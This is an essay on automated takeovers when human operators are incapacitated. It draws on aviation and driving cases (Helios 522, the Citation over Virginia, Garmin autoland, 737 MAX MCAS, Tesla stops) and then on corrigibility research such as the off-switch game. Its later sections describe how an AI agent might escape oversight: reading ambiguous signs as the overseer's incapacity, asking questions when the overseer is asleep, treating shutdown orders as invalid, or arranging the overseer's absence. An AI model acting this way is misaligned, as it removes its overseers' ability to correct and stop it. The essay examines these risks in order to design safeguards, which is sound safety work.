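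The main events, in Coordinated Universal Time, were:

- 06:12:38: As the aircraft climbed through 12,040 feet, a horn warned that the cabin pressure had fallen to the level found at 10,000 feet.
- 06:14: Oxygen masks dropped in the passenger cabin.
- 06:20:21: The captain's last radio conversation ended, at 28,900 feet.
- 06:23:32: The aircraft levelled off at 34,000 feet.
- 07:29: It flew over Athens airport, still at 34,000 feet, and soon entered a holding pattern.
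- 08:23:51: Two fighters intercepted it. One of their pilots saw an empty captain's seat and someone slumped over the first officer's controls.
- 08:49:50: The left engine ran out of fuel.
- 09:03:32: The aircraft hit a hillside, killing all 121 people on board.

The aircraft's pressure controller recorded dangerously low cabin pressure almost eight minutes before the pilots went silent. Within about two minutes, the pressure fell past the equivalent of 10,000, 13,500 and 14,700 feet. The aircraft sounded a horn and released the oxygen masks, but it had no function to descend automatically.

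The same horn also warns of incorrect take-off settings, a warning that should sound only on the ground, and the pilots apparently confused the two. Eight seconds after it sounded, one of them disconnected the autopilot, then reconnected it four seconds later. Soon afterwards the throttles briefly moved back. The captain then radioed the airline about a take-off warning and the equipment cooling. When an engineer asked him to confirm that the pressurisation panel was on automatic, he asked in reply where the cooling system's circuit breakers were.

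A monitor that accepted any activity as a response would not have intervened after these inputs. The Airbus A350 descends automatically if its crew does not react to a pressure alert within 15 seconds, but the Helios crew did react in that time, in the wrong way. A system could have avoided counting this as a correct response by checking whether the pilots had stopped the climb. At the Helios aircraft's rate of climb, an automatic descent 15 seconds after the horn would have started at about 12,500 feet and reached thicker air almost immediately.

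The pilots were probably still able to fly at that point. The AAIASB places their incapacitation after 06:20:21, although it thinks lack of oxygen may have affected their thinking earlier. A strict test of incapacity would therefore have ruled out the takeover most likely to have saved everyone. This is a strong argument for letting low cabin pressure alone trigger a descent, as it now does on some aircraft, since the descent is brief and the pilots can cancel it.

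After the pilots lost consciousness, a monitor looking for erratic flight would have found nothing unusual, because the autopilot kept to the programmed route and even followed the path of an approach to Athens while still at 34,000 feet. The clearest sign in the aircraft's behaviour was that nobody started the descent. A simple challenge to the pilots would have revealed the problem about 50 minutes sooner.

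The aircraft could also have sounded an alarm in the cabin. Shortly before the left engine stopped, a man entered the cockpit and sat in the captain's seat. He was probably the cabin attendant who held a commercial pilot's licence. Five minutes later the cockpit recorder recorded a mayday call, then another in a very weak voice. A cabin alarm at 06:20 might have brought him to the cockpit with more than two hours of fuel left, provided he had portable oxygen. According to the AAIASB, the lack of cabin crew procedures for a climb that continues after the masks drop may have contributed to the accident.

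### The Citation over Virginia

The crash of a Cessna Citation, registration N611VG, left much less evidence. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), a 69-year-old pilot with about 34,500 flying hours took off from Elizabethton, Tennessee, at 13:13 local time on 4 June 2023. He was flying three passengers to Long Island, New York, without a co-pilot.

At 13:25 the pilot read back a clearance to climb to 34,000 feet. Three minutes later a controller told him to stop at 33,000 feet because of crossing traffic. He did not answer, and the aircraft continued to 34,000. It followed its flight plan to the destination, passed overhead at 14:32, turned south-west and flew on for 50 minutes. Fighter pilots arrived at about 15:20 and saw someone slumped from the left cockpit seat into the right one. The person did not react to radio calls, manoeuvres or flares. Two minutes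 later the aircraft spiralled into the ground near Montebello, Virginia, killing all four people on board.

The NTSB concluded that a loss of cabin pressure had probably incapacitated everyone on board, but could not determine what caused the loss or whether it was sudden. The pilot had some risk factors for heart disease, but a heart attack would not explain why the passengers also seemed incapacitated. Two days before the flight, a mechanic had noticed that the pilot's oxygen mask was missing and that the oxygen supply was at its minimum level. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had corrected either problem.

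A warning would have been of limited use to a pilot without oxygen. Between 30,000 and 35,000 feet, he would have had about half a minute to two minutes of useful consciousness, or half as long if the pressure fell suddenly. In that time he would have had to recognise the problem and begin descending, while the lack of oxygen made both harder. The Citation had a red light for low cabin pressure, but nobody knows whether it came on, because the aircraft had no flight data recorder and investigators never found a cockpit voice recorder.

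The earliest known evidence of incapacity was that the aircraft climbed past 33,000 feet, the limit set by a spoken instruction. The controller could recognize this as a mistake, but the aircraft's systems could not, because the autopilot was still set to climb to 34,000 feet. To detect the incapacity, an onboard system would have needed to use the cabin pressure or challenge the pilot.

The deadline for starting a takeover depends on whether the aim was to save the people or only the aircraft. The table is based on a rough guess that descending and landing would have taken 30 minutes.

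| | Helios 522 (UTC) | Citation N611VG (local time) |
|---|---|---|
| Last sign that a pilot could respond | 06:20 | 13:25 |
| Descent needed to protect the people on board | From 06:13, and at the latest soon after 06:20 | Between 13:25 and 13:28, or very soon after |
| Last chance to start an automatic landing | About 08:20 | About 14:52 |
| Engine failure or loss of control | 08:50 | 15:22 |

An autoland started at the last possible moment might have landed both aircraft intact, but after more than an hour with so little oxygen, many of the people on board would probably have been dead or severely brain-damaged. For this kind of incapacity, descending early matters more than landing automatically. Autoland is still needed if the pilots do not wake at a lower altitude, or wake too confused to fly.

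### A landing by a passenger

Cabin pressure would not have helped detect a pilot's cardiac arrest on 4 October 2024. The 78-year-old was flying a Beechcraft King Air C90A from Henderson, near Las Vegas, to Monterey, California, with one passenger, who had no pilot's licence. According to Wilder's *NTSB* (2026), a summary of the investigators' final report, the pilot became unresponsive at 20,000 feet. The passenger started CPR, then radioed air traffic control and landed at Bakersfield with a controller's guidance. The pilot died, and his autopsy showed severe heart disease and scarring from an earlier heart attack.

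Business Jet Traveler's *Passenger Lands King Air C90 after Pilot Medical Issue* reports that the aircraft ran off the runway onto grass, although Wilder says it was undamaged. The landing only slightly weakens the assumption that an aircraft without a capable pilot will crash, because this passenger had advantages that many would lack. The passenger could work the radio, had a controller who could help, and was in an aircraft that stayed under control during the CPR.

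A passenger in the next seat can recognise a collapse much sooner than an inactivity timer can, and press the autoland button. Garmin offers autoland retrofits for the King Air 200 and 300 series, but its spokeswoman did not mention the smaller C90 when AIN asked. With autoland, the passenger could have continued CPR during the descent, which nobody can do while flying an approach. The pilot might still have died, because even a prompt landing from 20,000 feet takes many minutes.

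### The first automatic landing

The King Air B200 that landed itself near Denver on 20 December 2025 lost pressure much as the Learjet and the Citation had, but its pilots had working oxygen masks and used them. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that the 1984 aircraft had been fitted with autoland only ten months before the flight. Two pilots were flying it from Aspen without passengers when it lost pressure climbing through 23,000 feet. The aircraft began an emergency descent, and autoland then took control, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport and started broadcasting "pilot incapacitation".

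AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes Chris Townsley, chief executive of the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, on why the pilots left the system on. He cited the cloud, icing and mountains, the unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. He said the pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

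He used "all-or-nothing" to mean that the pilots could not keep only the parts of the system they wanted. A crew might reasonably want autoland to fly while they chose the airport or spoke to controllers, but taking back either job meant cancelling the whole landing. The pilots could then have used the aircraft's ordinary autopilot instead of flying by hand, but they would have had to set it up and plan a new route while wearing masks in icing conditions.

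The radio restriction immediately affected the tower controller and other pilots. Ryan Barstad, another pilot in the area, told AIN that he heard a crew member on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure. But the crew could not switch to the tower's frequency without cancelling autoland, so they had no direct way to correct the repeated automatic messages the controller was hearing there about incapacitated pilots. The controller described the aircraft to another pilot as having no radio, and later cleared it to land on any runway in case its pilots could hear. When the King Air was still two miles from landing, the controller told another pilot that the airport was closed and that it was unclear when it would reopen.

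The route also drew criticism, the most detailed of it from an anonymous reader commenting on AVweb's article. The reader wrote that the aircraft spent ten minutes crossing the mountains at 18,000 feet with an unpressurised cabin, then took another six minutes to descend to 10,000. The reader thought it should have turned west, where the ground drops towards Grand Junction and it could have descended earlier.

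If those figures are right, the criticism matters more for an unconscious crew than for this one. Pilots with working masks can safely spend ten minutes at 18,000 feet, but unconscious pilots without oxygen need to get lower quickly. Colorado's highest peak is about 14,400 feet, so autoland's minimum clearance of 1,000 feet would not by itself require staying at 18,000 feet. The system may have applied a wider margin over mountains, or chosen the airport for its weather and runway. Without the recorded flight data, outsiders can't tell whether it made a poor choice.

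The reader also suggested that fear and bad training might have incapacitated the pilots, even though they were conscious. Fear can incapacitate a pilot, but the reader's only evidence was the crew's decision to leave autoland on.

The FAA said it was investigating and told The Air Current that its follow-up might include new training and procedures. It has not yet published a finding on the cause of the pressure loss or on the crew's decision. In June 2026 a Garmin spokeswoman told AIN that the system had "performed as expected".

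### Wrong and useful

The takeover was wrong because the pilots could still fly. They then chose to leave it in place, knowing more about their condition than the system did, and that was probably useful to them. Automatic flight reduced their work in bad conditions and protected them if an oxygen mask failed or the unexplained fault got worse. They could have cancelled the landing and pressed the autoland button later if they felt unwell, but a pilot short of oxygen often feels fine.

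The threshold example shows roughly how large that risk had to be. If capable pilots are watching and can prevent nine in ten of the accidents that autoland would otherwise cause, leaving it on is worthwhile when the chance of later incapacity is above about 0.1%. After an unexplained loss of pressure, the chance could easily be higher than that. But the pilots could prevent those accidents only if they knew the system's limits, such as its inability to go around, which the flight manual left out.

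The landing helped the crew but disrupted others, who had to keep clear of an aircraft that neither followed instructions nor left the runway. The disruption was modest that day. At a busier airport, a crew that was coping well would have a stronger reason to cancel the landing, or at least to tell controllers on the emergency frequency that they were conscious.

### Who was accountable

Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. Townsley relied on that authority to justify leaving autoland on, although the flight manual reserves the system for incapacitation. Specialist publications differ on its purpose, and King Air Magazine describes it as a tool for other emergencies as well.

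The Air Current judged that if the landing had gone badly, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed for using the system, whether or not they had enough information to supervise it. Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation certification, told the publication that only a person or an organisation of people can be accountable. She also said that automating a whole function is generally safer because it leaves less room for misunderstandings between people and machines. Garmin automated the whole function by assuming that the pilots would be incapacitated. With two capable pilots watching the system, such misunderstandings were possible again.

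Brandon Suarez of the autopilot developer Reliable Robotics asks what information and control a person needs before others can hold them accountable. If accountability depends on both, responsibility for the King Air flight should be divided. The pilots were accountable for leaving autoland on, since they could have cancelled it at any time. Garmin was accountable for the false broadcast and the radio restriction, which the pilots could not change without cancelling autoland. If the aircraft had hit a vehicle on the runway because the crew expected the aircraft to climb away, Garmin and the FAA, which approved the manual, would have deserved much of the blame.

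Cirrus faced a similar dispute after it introduced a whole-aircraft parachute in 1998. Some pilots used it when they could perhaps have landed normally, and other pilots criticised them. The company now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and its use has become accepted. If autoland became equally accepted, pilots could be less likely to cancel it just to avoid criticism. But the comparison is limited because autoland, unlike a parachute, also selects an airport and tells controllers that the pilot is incapacitated.

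Garmin described the December landing as the first use of autoland "from start-to-finish in an actual emergency". This description does not rule out partial activations, such as the one near Austin in 2024. That may be why Daleo still counted only one activation in October 2026.

### When pilots could not overrule the software

The Helios accident supports letting a machine act on a danger without first judging whether the pilots are incapacitated, but two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show that this can be deadly when the danger is not real. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

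Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS did not assess whether the pilots were incapacitated, so these accidents were not takeovers in that sense. It used only one of the two sensors, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. On the Lion Air flight it read about 21 degrees too high. The software therefore kept pushing the nose down unnecessarily while capable pilots fought to keep it up.

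A pilot could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but the software could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before handing the controls to the first officer, and the aircraft soon dived. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down movements of the tail, but Boeing had disabled that protection for MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

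Pilots could stop MCAS completely by cutting electrical power to the motor that moved the tail surface. A different Lion Air crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before it crashed. The Ethiopian crew, who had been told about the procedure after that crash, also cut the power. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They apparently restored power to use the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

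Near Austin, autoland's warning reappeared within five seconds of its deactivation, much too soon for a new finding about the pilot. An override has to end a takeover rather than pause it for a few seconds, which complicates the idea of continuing to monitor a pilot who has cancelled autoland. Before taking control again, the system should need fresh evidence, such as another missed challenge, because otherwise the fault that caused the first takeover can cause the next one.

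The override must also still work after the system has made the situation worse, so testing it in level flight is not enough. Boeing's revised software compares readings from both sensors, acts only once for each apparent danger, and cannot move the tail further than pilots can counter with the column. These changes address the three main weaknesses of the original design, and the first two would also suit a system that judges whether a person is incapacitated. If a camera and a heart monitor give conflicting readings on whether a driver is conscious, the system should at least prompt the driver for a response before stopping the car.

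### Stops on the road

Police have documented cases in which cars stopped for unconscious drivers and cases in which they failed to. In July 2021, Norwegian police reported that a Tesla had stopped in a tunnel with its hazard lights on after its driver fell unconscious. They suspected he was drunk. The car's driver assistance had kept it in its lane until it stopped. The takeover was correct, although it left a stationary car inside a tunnel.

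In November 2018, California Highway Patrol officers found a Tesla driver apparently asleep at about 70 miles an hour (113 km/h). He did not react to lights or a siren. Suspecting that the assistance system was on, the officers drove in front of the car and slowed down, and it slowed behind them. They needed about seven miles (11 km) to stop it. The car kept a safe distance from the police car but did not stop on its own when its driver was unresponsive.

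In December 2022, police near Bamberg in Germany followed a Tesla at about 110 km/h for some 15 minutes while its driver reclined with his eyes closed and his hands off the wheel. He eventually woke and pulled over. Officers found a weight of the kind drivers attach to the steering wheel to imitate the pressure of a hand. If he had used it, the car would have recorded an attentive driver throughout, though a camera that checked his eyes would have been much harder to fool.

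These cases come from police reports, so they over-represent dramatic events and drivers suspected of an offence. If a car stops itself on the hard shoulder when its driver has a seizure, the event may appear only in an ambulance record, which may not mention what the car did.

Reports of false activation mostly concern braking for obstacles rather than stopping for an unresponsive driver. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints in nine months that cars had braked unexpectedly while using driver assistance. The cars were apparently reacting to obstacles that were not there. The complaints show that false braking happens often enough to alarm owners, but they don't give a rate, because one owner may complain once about many events and most owners probably never complain. They also don't show how often a car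 stops because it has wrongly classified its driver as unconscious.

### Gaps in the evidence

Accident investigators usually examine missed takeovers because these end in crashes. When a system takes over wrongly and the pilot cancels it in two seconds, there is no crash to investigate. The Austin activation became public in an NTSB report about an object striking the aircraft's windscreen. Without the impact, it might have stayed between the owner and the manufacturer. Cases in which pilots fall asleep, wake and land normally might also go unreported. A regulator therefore cannot use the public record to find the false-alarm rate or the number of incapacitations, which it would need to compare with the threshold formula.

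There are also too few successful landings to establish how reliable the system is. The only full activation succeeded, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a system that works only 5% of the time. Garmin's test flights make such a low rate very unlikely, but healthy pilots were on board ready to intervene, and outsiders cannot examine the results.

Accident records can misdescribe even a well-known event. The OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), an entry in an international AI incident database, lists an ABC News headline saying the King Air's pilot was incapacitated. Someone counting takeovers from headlines would count this landing as a correct takeover. The entry's automated explanation also gives the prevention of harm as a reason to classify the event as an incident, so the database's totals mix rescues with failures.

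The accidents are also hard to use for testing detectors. Investigators know when the Helios and Citation pilots last spoke, but not when they became unable to fly, because no instrument measured their condition and no available recording covers the critical minutes in the cockpit. If a detector had raised an alarm two minutes before the last radio call, nobody could tell whether it was right.

Better reporting would help only if manufacturers and regulators acted on it. Before the Helios accident, flight crews around the world had reported mistaking the cabin pressure horn for the take-off warning. The AAIASB listed the manufacturer's ineffective response to earlier pressurisation incidents among the accident's underlying causes.

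## Whether taking over conflicts with corrigibility

The pilots of the two 737 MAX aircraft could not correct software that was acting on a faulty sensor. Autoland is much easier to correct, because pressing one button ends the landing and the system cannot resist. A more capable AI system might be able to resist, and permission to act without its overseer might give it a reason to do so.

### Acting without an instruction and resisting one

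*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) lists four minimum requirements for a corrigible system. A takeover can meet or violate each of them.

| A corrigible system should | A takeover respects this if | A takeover breaches this if |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off | it ends when the person orders it to | the system treats the order as a symptom of confusion |
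| Not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | the system reports truthfully what it inferred and did | the system sends a challenge when the person is sure to miss it |
| Tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | the system tries to wake the overseer or find another one | the system tells nobody that the overseer has gone silent |
| Preserve people's ability to correct it and any systems it creates | every control works as it did before | the system starts other agents that keep running after it stops |

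Acting without an instruction is different from resisting one, and only resistance directly breaches the duty to tolerate correction. When a pilot is unconscious and giving no orders, an autoland system that turns towards an airport isn't resisting anyone. But instructions the person gave before becoming incapacitated still apply. If an overseer tells an AI agent to make no payments without approval and then falls ill, an agent that pays a supplier anyway is disobeying that instruction, even though the overseer can't object.

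An overseer is a safety measure, so the duty to repair safety measures also applies when the overseer is incapacitated. If the overseer collapses, a corrigible system should try to restore oversight by waking them or calling someone else. That duty does not permit the system to do the overseer's job in the meantime.

Soares and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical version for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause a press, and build only successors that obey the button too. Otherwise it should pursue its ordinary goal. These requirements allow far too much when the overseer is incapacitated, because nobody presses the button. An agent could meet all of them while spending a company's money all night as its overseer was in hospital.

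*Human Control* proves that a system does the person no harm on average if it obeys shutdown orders and two other conditions hold. The person must be vigilant, which means ordering a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping. The system must also be cautious, which means turning it off does no harm on average. An unconscious pilot cannot be vigilant, and turning off the autopilot when nobody else is flying the aircraft is harmful. The proof therefore does not cover the cases in which a takeover is most useful.

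*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* relies on the same two assumptions to show that its proposed agent is beneficial. The agent ranks deference above everything else, so it waits for a person's decision whenever waiting is possible. The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a system can accept every correction and still do harm, or resist correction and still do good. For example, an aircraft that waited for an unconscious pilot's answer until it ran out of fuel would be corrigible even though everyone on board would die.

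### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use a simple game to work out when a robot has a reason to wait for a person. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It wants whatever is best for the person but does not know U, while the person does. It has three options:

- act at once and bypass the person, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
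- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action only if its value, U, is positive. Waiting for the person's decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible. This is never less than the value of acting without waiting, E[U], or of switching off, 0.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to U = +10 and 0.3 to U = −10. Acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 7, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm, so the robot gains 3 by leaving its off switch alone.

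That gain depends on the robot's uncertainty and on the person's competence. A robot that is certain U is +10 gains nothing by waiting, and acting is better if it has any doubt about the person's judgement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that being switched off is like being struck by lightning when the person's choice is unrelated to U. If the person presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only 2 and the robot should act.

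One published example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A robot that judges its overseer to be incapacitated treats the overseer like the toddler, so the same reasoning is an argument against leaving the switch within the overseer's reach.

### Adding the possibility of silence

The person in the game always makes a choice. The following extension, which does not come from the published papers, adds the possibility that the person cannot answer. Let q be the probability that the person is capable and answers. Otherwise there is silence, which leads to a default worth S. A capable person chooses the better of the action and the default, so

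value of waiting = q × E[max(U, S)] + (1 − q) × S

value of acting = E[U].

The robot should therefore wait if

q ≥ (E[U] − S) / (E[max(U, S)] − S).

With the same values of U and a harmless default (S = 0), waiting is worth 7q and acting is worth 4, so the robot waits only if q is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Once it thinks the person is more than 43% likely to be incapacitated, it acts without oversight, although the action is 30% likely to do harm.

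The result changes greatly with the value of the default:

| Value of the default (S) | The robot waits if the chance of a capable answer is at least |
|---|---|
| 4 or more | 0% (it always waits) |
| 2 | 36% |
| 0 | 57% |
| −5 | 86% |
| −10 or less | 100% |

An aircraft with nobody flying it belongs in the last row. If S is −100, waiting is worth 104q − 100. Even if the person is 99% likely to answer, waiting is worth about 3, while acting is worth 4. The robot therefore acts unless the person is certain to answer. Even then, it gains nothing by asking, because the worst result of acting (−10) is better than the default.

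Whether a system has a reason to take over therefore depends largely on how good the safe default is. An aircraft in flight has no good default, but many office tasks do because they can wait until morning. Designers can often improve the default, for instance by having an agent regularly save its work in a form that a colleague can pick up. A better default weakens the case for a takeover even if the system is no better at judging whether people are incapacitated.

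A system can also free itself from oversight by misjudging how bad it would be to do nothing. An agent that treats a missed deadline as a disaster will see a strong reason to act, even if its overseer would have been happy to wait.

Overconfidence has a similar effect, making robots that are confident and wrong the least willing to wait for a second opinion, even though they need one most. If the default is worth 0 and the robot thinks its action is 90% likely to be good, it waits only if the person is at least 89% likely to be capable. At 99% confidence in the action, that threshold rises to about 99%.

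The calculation assumes that silence means no. If silence means yes, waiting is worth q × E[max(U, S)] + (1 − q) × E[U], which is never less than the value of acting. In the original example, waiting is then worth 4 + 3q. A robot would therefore always ask first if asking took no time. Autoland's countdown works this way. The aircraft displays a warning, and the landing goes ahead unless someone cancels it.

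Treating silence as permission removes the robot's reason to bypass the person, but then an unconscious person counts as approving everything. Most pilots would want that for a landing, but most account holders would not want it for a bank transfer. The principal should therefore decide in advance what silence means for each kind of action, because a system that decides for itself can choose the meaning that suits its plan.

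### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant helps a person delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

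| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (the files remain, but nothing breaks) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, even though both want the same thing.

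The assistant acts alone when the penalty for a mistake is 1 and asks when it is 5. This policy still works reasonably well if the person is asleep and the code does not run without a reply, scoring 0.5 on average, while always asking scores 0. This favours giving a system permission to act alone on minor matters over making it choose between full control and complete inaction.

Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without any loss. An unconscious pilot has no information to add, so asking only confirms that the pilot is unresponsive. But a person with impaired judgement can still give a useful answer if they know something the system does not. A drowsy pilot, for example, may have seen a truck on the runway, which autoland cannot detect.

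An assistant can ask less often when the person is better informed. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the person knows only the first digit. If the person knows the exact version, the assistant's best policy is to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. A designer who wants a system to consult its overseer has to require it directly, because keeping the overseer well informed may not be enough.

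### People who give bad orders

A partly incapacitated person may still give orders, and some of them will be bad. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders and then acts on its best estimate. If its model of the person is correct, it never does worse on average than a robot that obeys every order. Unless the person's orders are perfect, it does better, but only because it sometimes disobeys.

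In the long run, the robot gains more from disobeying people who make more mistakes, but it also takes longer to learn what they want, because erratic orders are poor evidence. A system dealing with an incapacitated person would therefore have to rely on what it had learned while that person was well. If it had only just met its principal, it would have learned very little.

The advantage can disappear if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left out some of the features the person cared about. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient and did much less damage. Autoland is missing a relevant feature, because it can't detect vehicles on the runway. If it judged orders by whether they fitted its own information, a pilot's order to climb away to avoid a vehicle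 would look like confusion.

Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey its first few orders (ten in their simulation) while recording how often its own reasoning would have led it to follow them. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something and it should stay obedient. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes a robot that passes this check but is still dangerous, because it classes a good action and a bad one as the same. It appears to predict the person's orders perfectly, but when the trial period ends it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore shutdown orders permanently.

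Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. This advice suits takeovers because a system that is unsure whether an order comes from a confused person is also unsure whether its own model is complete.

### When the system's values are wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* also shows what happens when a programming error gives a robot the wrong values. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that its programmers have made a sign error. A robot with this error values the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. The error coincides with the −50 outcome 5% of the time, which contributes an average loss of 2.5, more than the person can gain in all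 the other cases combined.

Letting the person order a shutdown helps only if obedience to that order is hard-coded, because the faulty robot otherwise has no reason to obey. With hard-coding, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it ignores that order. This earns 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But the disaster becomes possible again if the robot can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order takes effect.

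The power to declare an overseer incapacitated can provide such an escape. Suppose a shutdown order counts only if it comes from a capable person, and the robot decides who is capable. The faulty robot can then avoid shutdown by concluding that the order is invalid, without breaking the button or disobeying an order it considers valid. Its mistaken values make that conclusion look plausible, because by those values the order gives up 54 points, which a sensible person would be unlikely to do.

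The paper recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. In a system that can take over, the module should carry out a stop order without assessing the person who gave it. The incapacity detector may start a takeover, but it should not affect whether the takeover ends.

### The argument that they conflict

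Takeovers are worrying partly because the system itself judges whether the condition for releasing it from oversight has been met. In the extended game, the robot estimates the chance that the person is capable, the value of its own action and the value of the default. An error in any of these estimates can therefore remove the oversight that was meant to catch the error.

An AI system may also benefit, by its own standards, from concluding that its overseer is incapacitated. Suppose an agent is certain that its action is worth +10 but expects a capable overseer to block it 30% of the time, leaving a default worth 0. Its expected value is 7 if it has to ask and 10 if it can act alone. Concluding that the overseer is incapacitated is therefore worth 3 to the agent, which gives it a reason to interpret ambiguous signs as incapacity or to ask its questions late at night, when the overseer is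 less likely to answer.

Soares and colleagues prove that an agent will give up something to prevent a press of its shutdown button if it expects to do better without one. If it expects to do better after a press, it will try to cause one. Utility indifference, a proposed remedy, compensates the agent after a press for whatever it would otherwise have expected to gain, so it has no reason to give up anything to change the chance of a press.

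Designers could try to make an agent indifferent to its overseer's incapacity, as they might make it indifferent to shutdown, but that approach has a flaw that would probably carry over. An agent indifferent to shutdown won't accept even a small inconvenience to make the heavy machinery it controls obey a shutdown order, so an agent indifferent to its overseer's incapacity might not take the trouble to wake the overseer.

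An agent compensated for being shut down behaves as if nobody will ever press its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent that values a coin landing heads at 10 and tails at 0. It builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, because it then counts only the cases where the coin lands heads. By analogy, an agent compensated for losing its overseer might arrange for the overseer to be absent whenever things went badly.

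A long takeover can make a system harder to correct even if it never disobeys. *Human Control* includes the caution condition to exclude systems that make themselves so indispensable that no sensible person would turn them off. An agent that ran a small business during its owner's six-month illness might become nearly that indispensable without intending to. If only the agent knew how the accounts worked by the end, the owner could still turn it off but would have good reason not to.

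If the owner dies during a takeover with no end date, there may be nobody to press the shutdown button, and the takeover could become permanent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that current proposals for governing AI agents all assume a principal who "persists, watches, and can be found". It calls agents that continue without one "feralized", because they keep the abilities they developed under a principal's care but not the principal's constraints.

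The argument from incentives is strongest against systems that can make broad plans and influence their overseers. Autoland can't plan to make a pilot faint, and its designers set its triggers before take-off. An agent that manages its overseer's calendar, sends messages and chooses when to ask has many more ways to affect whether the overseer answers.

### The argument that they are compatible

A takeover can also be a form of obedience. A pilot who takes off with autoland switched on has in effect instructed the aircraft to land if the pilot stops responding. If the pilot collapsed and the aircraft flew on until its fuel ran out, it would be failing to follow the last relevant instruction it had. When a principal authorises a takeover in advance like this, the system still follows the principal's judgement about what to do, because the principal has already chosen the action, its trigger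 and how silence should be interpreted.

The system still has to judge whether the person is incapacitated, but every conditional instruction requires a judgement of this kind. A car told to brake for obstacles has to decide what counts as an obstacle, and nobody considers it incorrigible for that. The judgement becomes dangerous when a finding of incapacity permits a wide range of actions that could serve the system's other goals. A narrow authorisation reduces this danger, because a system that can only land the aircraft gains little by wrongly declaring the pilot unfit.

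Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training AI systems with the single overriding goal of keeping their principals able to guide, correct and control them. Their examples of desired behaviour include small actions taken without permission. In one, an agent notices a rusty nail sticking out of a garage wall, checks that it can remove the nail without damage and put it back later, then removes it and tells the principal. Part of its reasoning is that a seriously ill or dead principal could not correct it. The same reasoning supports landing an aircraft for an unconscious pilot.

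This reasoning needs limits, because almost anything that keeps a principal healthy also helps the principal correct the agent. Potham and Harms say that an agent should not buy groceries unasked merely because a hungry principal is worse at correcting it. In another of their examples, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which temporarily makes them less able to correct the agent. The agent may suggest stopping and offer a treatment, but it may not secretly drug the principal to remove the craving, even though it expects the principal to approve afterwards. These examples are their judgements about how an agent should behave, intended as training material, and do not show that a trained system would behave this way.

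The nail example differs from the groceries example mainly because an injury might be irreversible, while removing the nail can be undone. An authorised takeover is likewise easiest to defend when waiting would cause permanent harm and the action leaves the principal's later choices open. Critch and Krueger suggest counting a shutdown as safe if it leaves things in a condition that a person can safely take over. By this definition, an emergency landing is a slow shutdown that ends safely with the aircraft stopped on a runway, and it is much easier to reconcile with corrigibility than continuing to the planned destination.

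An authorised system should also keep testing its conclusion that the person is incapacitated. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends that an AI agent stay uncertain about its principal's condition as well as the principal's preferences, and preserve the channels through which the principal can redirect or stop it. During a takeover, the system should therefore keep checking whether the person has recovered, because its original assessment becomes less reliable over time.

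### A confused principal who orders the system to stop

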